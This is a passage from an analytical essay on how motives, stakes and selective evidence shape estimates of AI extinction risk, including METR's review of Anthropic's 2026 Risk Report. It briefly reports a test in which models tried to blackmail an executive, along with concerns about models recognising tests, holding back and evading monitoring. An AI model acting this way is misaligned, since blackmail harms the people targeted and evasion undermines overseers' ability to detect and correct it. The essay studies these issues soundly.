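The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, said that some people in her position have to decide whether to have children in what may be the most important years of their careers, and that many have relatives who don't understand why they worry. But she also remembered "a high" when she first came to believe in existential risks. Greenberg said that special knowledge about the fate of the world is "an incredibly attractive idea", which is close to what the critics say. Therapists told Rodriguez that people often start with this excitement and later slide into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. If that order is typical,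 the belief is most rewarding while newcomers are deciding whether to accept it, and they face the hardships only after they have changed jobs.

Sacrifices may stop lowering Ruth's estimate once she has made them. The prospect of giving up her pension, taking a pay cut or putting off having a child gives her a reason to hope the risk is small. Afterwards, she has a reason not to doubt her belief, as Dorothy Martin's follower Laughead did. Fear can also raise an estimate directly, since someone who keeps imagining drones may come to find them more plausible.

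Many pessimists also love the technology. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky visited his company in New York in 2000 to persuade it to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. During the visit Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Someone who hopes that a well-aligned AI would end disease has a strong motive to overrate good news about alignment. But enthusiasts also expect AI to become enormously powerful, and people must believe that to think it will kill everyone. Loving the technology can therefore lower one part of a person's p(doom) and raise another.

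### What optimists have at stake

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, so it could lose money if fear of extinction leads to strict regulation. His scheme of Baptists and bootleggers counts chief executives who profit from regulation as bootleggers, but has no category for investors who profit when it fails. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against AI regulation. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveys 18 of the firm's investments, including AI companion apps linked to suicide. He chose the most notorious ones, so they aren't a fair sample, but rules much milder than a ban on superintelligence could hurt some of them.

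None of this shows that Andreessen is insincere. Someone who thinks AI will save the world would naturally invest in it, just as someone who thinks it will end the world might take a job trying to prevent that. His claim that AI can no more want something than a toaster can would be equally strong or weak if he had no money in AI.

The pro-industry side doesn't always have more money to spend on politics. By Gage's count, pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million on the 2026 midterms, while AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Andreessen's fund started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the quarter before the election.

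Goertzel also has companies, but he may have more at stake in his life's work. He has been trying to build AGI since at least 2000, and his teams at SingularityNET and TrueAGI are developing a system called Hyperon. He argues that AGI will be safer if its design differs from that of today's chatbots and if thousands of groups govern it together. Hyperon and the decentralised platforms he works on fit that description. This is a reason to look closely at his argument, but he says he chose these designs partly because he thought they were safer.

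Pessimists have said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel replies that nobody will pick one at random, because developers will start an AI off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. Whether training instils those values doesn't depend on who runs SingularityNET, so readers can assess the argument without trusting Goertzel. He also concedes that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, and says he has "no doubt" that Yudkowsky believes his own message.

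Most people who dismiss the danger don't own an AI company, but they may still want life to go on as it is. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes an evening in a Westminster pub in January 2020, when a government economist told colleagues that everyone was overreacting to a virus in China. The writer had a half-formed objection, kept it to himself and felt a little reassured. A few weeks later, he and his housemates rolled their eyes at another who was carrying crates of canned food upstairs. When a friend asked for his p(doom) in 2023, he said part of him thought "things are usually fine", and settled on "maybe like 20%". Things usually are fine, so a calm person may be thinking wishfully or may just have a good sense of how rare disasters are.

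### Heroes who build AI

Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". On this view, AI investors save lives that campaigners for a pause would endanger.

Some invented figures show how this kind of heroism depends on a low p(doom). About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 6,800 an hour. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths if it didn't destroy us, and that an engineer's career makes it arrive an hour sooner. If all goes well, she saves about 3,400 lives. But suppose her haste also raises the odds of extinction by one part in 100,000, the same amount by which the safety researcher in the earlier example lowered them.

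| Her estimate of the risk | Lives she expects to save through cures | Lives she expects to cost through added risk | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,397 | 82 | +3,315 |
| 1% | 3,366 | 812 | +2,554 |
| 4% | 3,264 | 3,149 | +115 |
| 10% | 3,060 | 7,380 | −4,320 |
| 30% | 2,380 | 17,220 | −14,840 |

If an engineer estimates the risk at above about 4%, she does more harm than good by her own reckoning. If she wants to be a hero, she therefore has a motive to keep her estimate below that. The exact threshold depends on the invented figures, but some threshold exists whenever hurrying adds to the danger.

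She can avoid the problem by deciding that her company is more careful than its rivals, so her work lowers the risk of extinction. A fairly high p(doom) then makes that work look more important. Torres suspects that many founders reasoned this way. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Torres notes that Shane Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world" in the year he co-founded OpenAI. Torres thinks they expected somebody to build AGI eventually and concluded that it might as well be them.

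David Krueger, an AI researcher, described a similar mixture of motives in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said that people build AI partly because they think "somebody else will" if they don't, and partly to make a lot of money. He added that some of them want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. Someone with that last motive could have a very high p(doom) and welcome the outcome.

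Critics outside the industry also have a stake. Torres ends by saying that it's time to "let someone else have the mic", and as a historian of ideas about human extinction, Torres might get more attention if that happened.

Musk doesn't fit neatly on either side. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, the year after he called AI our biggest existential threat. In early 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. Perhaps he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, or perhaps he saw that nobody was going to stop and thought the world would be safer if he competed. The timing fits both explanations. He also tells people not to bother saving for retirement, according to Fortune, because AI will bring a world without scarcity, whereas Soares stopped adding to his own pension because he doubts he'll live to need it. Musk has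 a great deal of money in AI and still puts the chance of doom at around 20%, so a financial stake doesn't push everyone's estimate close to zero.

### How often do people argue about motives?

For *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used three language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers broke the reasoning for each conclusion into one or more chains of premises and grouped chains that relied on the same mechanism. Five of the resulting 70 groups concern the other side's motives or habits of mind.

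| Argument | Made by | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are complacent, or deny the risks because they are unsettling | Pessimists | 6 | 6 |
| Fear of doom gets in the way of progress and can be used to control regulation | Optimists | 4 | 4 |
| Fear of AI comes from culture and a century of fiction about robot takeovers | Optimists | 2 | 2 |
| Alarm comes from status anxiety among men used to being the smartest | Optimists | 1 | 1 |
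| Talk of doom resembles a new religion | Optimists | 1 | 1 |

That makes six of the pessimists' 115 chains and eight of the optimists' 101. Even these counts are on the high side, because the groups are broad. Some of the six pessimists may have complained only that people don't grasp the danger, and a guest can say that fear serves regulators without saying why anyone is afraid. Status anxiety is the only one of the optimists' arguments that clearly explains alarm by a motive, and it concerns a threat to people's standing, not a reward for warning. None of the 38 groups of optimistic arguments is about pessimists getting purpose or a heroic role from their belief.

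On this evidence, the argument from motives is a small part of the debate, though podcast guests may be politer than essayists, and the researchers studied only what people said, not why they said it. Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists about extinction. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Motives could still influence these disagreements, because nobody can yet check most of the forecasts.

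### Why the motives don't cancel

Even if pessimists have motives to exaggerate and optimists have motives to minimise, the truth need not be in the middle. Suppose Ruth says 25% and an investor says 2%. The evidence might support a figure close to 25% if his motives are much stronger than hers, or close to 2% if hers are much stronger. The right figure could even be above both, if dread has lowered Ruth's estimate more than her sense of purpose has raised it. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

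The motives also affect different people. Money may sway a few hundred investors and founders, who can pay for campaigns, while the comfort of expecting a normal future may sway millions who never think about AI risk. Dread mostly affects people who already believe in the danger, and it may drive some of them out of the field. If those who leave feel more fear than purpose, those who stay will be the ones who find the belief most rewarding. Dread would then strengthen a selection effect that critics complain about.

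The investor's bias also doesn't correct Ruth's. If she started at 10% and talked herself into a higher estimate, that estimate is still too high, however much money he has in AI. Pessimists who answer every question about their motives by pointing to Andreessen's portfolio are changing the subject, as Andreessen did when he turned from their arguments to their motives.

If motives bias both sides, a listener has reason to be less sure of both Ruth's 25% and the investor's 2%, but no particular reason to lower her own estimate. She still has to consider the questions that divide LeCun and Yampolskiy. Researchers can track from year to year whether safety measures are keeping up with AI's abilities, but they can't safely test whether people would recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

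## How much should a listener discount a warning from someone with a stake in it?

A listener who can't tell whose motives are stronger may be tempted to ignore the arguments and look only at who gains from what. In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis made fun of this habit and called it Bulverism, after an invented character named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver decided that he never had to refute anyone, because he could assume his opponent was wrong and go straight to explaining how he had become so silly.

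Bulver's mother may have been right about her husband's motives, and perhaps he did enjoy lecturing her, but he was also right about triangles. Someone who commits the genetic fallacy at least argues from a belief's origin that it is false, whereas a Bulverist assumes from the start that it is false. Ng came close to this when he assumed that the dangers of AI were unrealistic, although he would rather people argued about substance than motives.

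Lewis also imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to work through the sum yourself rather than study the man's psychology. His wishes become relevant only if the sum is wrong, because they might explain the mistake.

This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But if the man asks for a loan and the bank manager has only his word that he is rich, she would be foolish to ignore what he stands to gain by saying so. Most people who hear an AI researcher's p(doom) are in a similar position, with only the researcher's word to go on.

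### When the origin of a belief matters

Some explanations of a belief support it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. That memory is also a good reason for the belief. Similarly, if Ruth worries about AI because she watched a model blackmail an executive in a test, what she saw is also a reason to worry. An explanation undermines a belief when the cause it identifies would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

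Even then, showing that Ruth needed a purpose in life weakens a listener's reasons more than hers. Her reasons for thinking AI is dangerous are the experiments and arguments she has read, and her need for purpose doesn't make these any better or worse. But a listener who thought "Ruth has studied this for years and says 30%, so the danger is probably real" was using her belief as evidence. He loses that evidence if her need for purpose would have led her to 30% anyway.

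Irrelevant influences such as upbringing and friends shape everyone's beliefs. The philosopher Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that learning about one should lower your confidence only to the extent that it gives you good independent reason to think you're mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief in dispute. Suppose Ruth discovers that she would have become a sceptic if she had shared a flat with different people. That is unsettling, but it doesn't tell her which flatmates would have led her to the truth. If a study found that researchers raise their estimates by half after a year of speaking invitations, with no change in the evidence, and Ruth had had such a year, she would have good reason to lower her estimate. It would be unreasonable to demand that she first prove her judgement reliable without using any of it, because nobody could do that.

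Ballantyne (2015) looks at the problem from the listener's side in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, using an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Suppose you're at a high-school music contest, convinced that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion without assuming that you were right about Kirsten.

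Ballantyne then supposes that the father is a professional judge at such contests, whose training helps him avoid favouring his own students. In that case, it's much less clear that you should discount what he says. To dismiss someone as biased, you need good reason to think that something tends to distort judgements of this kind and that it applies to this person. You also need to have looked properly for anything that might counteract it.

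The father is an easy case because parents' bias toward their children's music is well known. AI researchers are harder to assess because nobody has measured whether purpose or attention distorts their estimates. Critics also rarely check whether a researcher has anything comparable to the judge's training. Ruth, for example, might have a good record of forecasting AI progress, or she might have lowered her estimate when governments began to take the danger seriously, as some of the concerned forecasters did in 2023. Either would be a reason to discount her warning less.

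It's also too easy to think of motives. In a dispute about Anthropic's conduct, Amodei listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei admitted people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. If a theory of someone's motives fits whatever they do, their behaviour can't be evidence for it.

The listener has biases too, and psychologists have found that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq saw more self-interest in it than students who agreed. We judge other people's bias by what they do, but judge our own by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it. Ballantyne compares this to a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude, who may feel that her fuel calculations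 are fine when she is short of oxygen, and so needs a detector to tell her whether she can trust them. Trying hard to be fair is a poor way to detect bias, and psychologists have found that people who try to argue against their first judgement sometimes end up more convinced of it.

Ballantyne concludes that we can't dismiss people as biased as often as we'd like, so we should hold our own controversial views less confidently. By this reasoning, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% should give Ruth's 30% some weight unless he can show why it deserves none. Ruth should take well-informed people who say 1% just as seriously.

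### What a biased warning is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high and a 90% chance that it's low. A neutral expert will warn him 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% of the time if it's low, and will otherwise reassure him. Her warning therefore multiplies the odds he gives to high risk by four, which raises his estimate from 10% to about 31%.

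An expert who gains from alarm is more likely to warn whether the risk is high or low. Suppose she warns 95% of the time if it's high and 70% if it's low. Her warning multiplies the listener's odds that the risk is high by only 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.36, which raises his estimate from 10% to about 13%. The table adds an expert who would warn whatever the evidence, and one who gains from reassuring people. All the figures are invented.

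| Expert | Warns if the risk is high | Warns if the risk is low | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 95% | 70% | 13% | 2% |
| Would warn regardless | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never reassures |
| Gains from reassurance | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |

None of the warnings lowers the listener's estimate below the 10% he started with. A warning could lower it only if the expert were more likely to give it when the risk was low, and wanting attention doesn't have that effect. A biased warning can be weak evidence of danger or no evidence at all, but it isn't evidence of safety.

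Learning that an expert has a stake in her warning can feel like evidence of safety to someone who has already trusted her. If he thought she was neutral, her warning raised his estimate of the risk to 31%, and he should lower it to 13% when he learns what she gains. He is only reversing most of his earlier increase, and has learned nothing new about AI. The fourth step of the argument from motives is correct in this case, but it wouldn't be if he had reached 31% by studying the evidence himself.

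An expert's bias also makes her statements more informative when they go against it. If someone who gains from alarm tells the listener not to worry, he should lower his estimate of the risk to about 2%, slightly lower than if a neutral expert had said it. A warning from someone who gains by reassuring people should raise his estimate to 40%. An investor in AI start-ups who says that his own companies frighten him is therefore worth listening to, unless he expects the warning to make them look impressive.

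It is hard for the listener to know which row an expert belongs in, but he could look at what she said about earlier dangers. If she has warned that every new model since 2019 might be the last, including ones that proved harmless, she probably warns often when the risk is low. If he thinks she is equally likely to be neutral or to gain from alarm, a warning should bring his estimate to about 18%.

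Real experts also give numbers. If Ruth's career depends on alarm and she says there is a 3% chance that AI will kill everyone, a newspaper could still print that as a warning. But it would be closer to reassurance for a listener who had expected her to say 30%.

### Ten warnings, or one warning ten times

Warnings from many biased experts can be strong evidence, but only if the experts didn't get their opinions from one another. Suppose ten experts who gain from alarm all warn the listener. If each reached her view independently, he should multiply his odds by 1.36 ten times, which brings him to about 70%. If nine are repeating the tenth, he should multiply only once and end at 13%. If the ten warnings come from three independent sources, he should end at about 22%.

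Experts may not be independent even if none of them copies another. If all ten work in offices where colleagues disapprove of low estimates, the same pressure could mislead all of them. Someone else may also have chosen which experts the listener hears. Ballantyne points out that a wise juror knows a lawyer will find experts who favour her side, and may discount what they say even if none of them is biased. Similarly, a television producer who wants an alarming programme can find ten sincere and careful researchers who put the risk above 30%, so their agreement is mostly evidence of how the producer chose them.

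Apart from any stake they have, ten engineers at one company may all be worried because they saw the same alarming result. Their warnings then count as roughly one piece of evidence, though that evidence could be very strong.

### Testimony and argument

All these calculations treat the expert's opinion as testimony, which a listener accepts because of who gives it. They don't apply in the same way to her arguments. Even if a mathematician will win a million dollars for a proof, other mathematicians needn't discount it, because they can check each line.

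A warning based on an experiment requires some trust in whoever ran it. Anthropic ran the test in which models tried to blackmail an executive, and it gains if people think it is good at finding dangerous behaviour. Another laboratory can give the same emails to the same models and count how many make threats. A reader who doesn't repeat the test has to trust that Anthropic ran it as described, but needn't accept the company's interpretation, and could still think the scenario was too artificial to matter.

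A p(doom) usually depends on all three kinds of support. Ruth might cite a mathematical result about goal-seeking systems, twenty experiments on current models, and her own judgment of how far these apply to a superintelligence. Her motives are irrelevant to the mathematics and matter only a little for the experiments, but they could greatly affect that judgment. A listener who can follow the answer will learn more by asking how she got from the experiments to 30% than by asking about her livelihood.

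### Who chose the evidence?

A listener who checks every argument can still be misled if someone with a motive chose which arguments he would hear. Yudkowsky (2007), himself a pessimist about AI risk, illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he can leave things out. He tells you that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have one. If there are enough signs to choose from, he can make an empty box seem likely to contain a diamond.

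We can put numbers on this with Yudkowsky's second example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how they chose which flips to report.

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Even if the speaker truthfully reports three heads, how sure you should be depends on how he chose which flips to report. If he chose those three flips before tossing, you should be 89% sure that the coin favours heads. If he always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and you should be only 6% sure. If he wanted you to think the coin favours heads, and would have named three heads whenever there were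 at least three, you should be 59% sure.

A safety institute that publishes only its alarming results, or a start-up that publishes only its reassuring ones, can give a misleading picture even if every result is sound. Funders who pay mostly for one kind of project can have the same effect. This is the best reply to people who say that motives don't matter because arguments stand on their own. Motives can affect which experiments a researcher runs, which she writes up and when she stops looking for objections. It helps if researchers announce their experiments in advance and report all of them, as many medical trials now do.

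Yudkowsky also warns against using this idea to dismiss any evidence you dislike. If an argument annoys you, you probably know the subject and have already heard your own side's best points. You then learn nothing new from finding that your opponent left them out, and "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence". He thinks selective evidence is most dangerous for people hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side.

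A newcomer at an evening with Nate Soares hears only one side, as does a reader whose first source is Andreessen's manifesto. They can do what a court does and hear from both sides, since each has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but worse when it has many sides. Whether AI will kill everyone is a question with many sides. Advocates for 95% and 1% may both neglect the reasons for 15%, as well as dangers short of extinction.

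### Can a good argument distinguish danger from fear?

Some people think that motives could make even good arguments useless. LessWrong users debated this under a post that suggested pessimists consider relaxing in 2028 if nothing terrible has happened by then. Its author described two possible worlds. In one, AI is about to destroy us. In the other, people are subconsciously terrified for other reasons, project their terror onto AI, and agree with one another because they're all doing the same thing. The author argued that we can't use a compelling argument for doom to tell which world we're in, because terrified people would produce compelling arguments in both.

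In terms of the earlier table, this makes pessimists experts who would warn whether or not the danger was real, so their warnings shouldn't change a listener's estimate of the risk. One commenter replied that this follows only if the effect of fear is overwhelming, and that if it is merely strong, good arguments are still some evidence. The commenter gave two observations that would be less likely if the danger were imaginary. First, leading AI scientists had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, whereas experts can usually see at once what's wrong with a crank's theory. Second, experiments had begun to confirm some claims that pessimists had first made on theoretical grounds.

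The author also went too far in saying that it doesn't matter how sound an argument is. If an argument is sound, its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so the danger is real no matter how frightened the person who came up with it was. But fear can make a bad argument look sound, so the author's worry applies most to the steps that people judge by feel, such as how a superintelligence would behave, and hardly at all to experimental results.

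Another participant pointed out that people can be terrified whether or not AI is dangerous, so the question is still how dangerous it is, and terror is something to correct for in answering it. Many people in that community put the chance of doom within ten years at 5–20%. The commenter thought that doubting some of their arguments would lower that figure but not change much about what they should do. The author answered that a person trapped in a burning building can have a panic attack, and proving that the building is on fire won't help him think clearly about the exits. Fear could distort which dangers people emphasise and what they do about them, even if they're right that there is a danger.

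One commenter suggested measuring how people feel, using a standard mood questionnaire or a smartwatch that records heart rate. Researchers could then see whether pessimists who take up exercise or meditation become calmer, and whether the calmer ones lower their estimates. If people calmed down and still said 30%, fear would be a poor explanation of the number. The commenter cautioned that people who worry about extinction may already differ from others in how much they exercise or meditate.

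### METR's review of Anthropic

Evidence can be hard to separate from judgement, as a recent case shows. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The company gains if people believe this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

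METR's assessment doesn't conflict with Hubinger's estimate of above 10%, which covers the next decade. METR was judging models from one summer, and its main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable.

Many claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combine measurements with a judgement about what those measurements mean. The table separates the measurements from the judgement for four of these claims.

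| Anthropic's claim | What someone with access could check | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly | How they score on tests of hiding what they do | Whether a model held back because it recognised the test |
| Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | How earlier models behaved | Whether new models will resemble them |
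| Safeguards are likely to limit the harm from known misalignment | How often monitoring catches bad behaviour in trials | Whether a model trying to escape notice would be as easy to catch |
| The report considers enough ways for things to go wrong | Which ways it lists | Whether it has missed one |

Anthropic concedes several of these weaknesses in the report's limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

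Readers can likewise check only some of the reviewers' conclusions. Outsiders can test what Anthropic's released models can do, so they can partly check the claim that the models weren't capable enough. They can also read the public report and decide whether it rules out misalignment. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company left out of the public version. Readers can't check those examples, so they have to take METR's word for it.

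The reviewers weren't fully independent of the company either. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they relied on what the company chose to write down. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes after hearing from the company and didn't alter any conclusion. The veto is still a filter of the kind Yudkowsky describes, because the public sees only the reviews that Anthropic allows. But Anthropic seems to filter loosely, since it allowed the reviewers to call its case far from adequate. In another review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had said that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

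Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties couldn't legally audit a company, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover friendships.

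These ties are a reason to be careful with METR's judgements, but Gyges doesn't use them to show that any particular judgement is wrong. METR could also be suspected of bias in either direction. Friends of Anthropic's staff might go easy on the company, but an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI matters more if AI is dangerous, so critics of the pessimists would expect it to exaggerate. Friendship would make it easier to write that the risk was low and harder to write that the report was inadequate, while an interest in alarm would do the opposite. So a reader should give more weight to whichever conclusion goes against the bias she suspects.

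Since October, METR has had much greater access to Anthropic, but this hasn't made its conclusions easier for outsiders to check. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reviewer's leanings could matter most when interpreting such evidence, and readers can't see it to judge for themselves.

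Ajeya Cotra, who worked on another of METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. She points out that publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra has a stake in people trusting METR, but readers can assess her proposal without trusting her. If METR followed it, readers would need to discount its reports only for possible dishonesty, which there is much less reason to suspect than bias on close calls.
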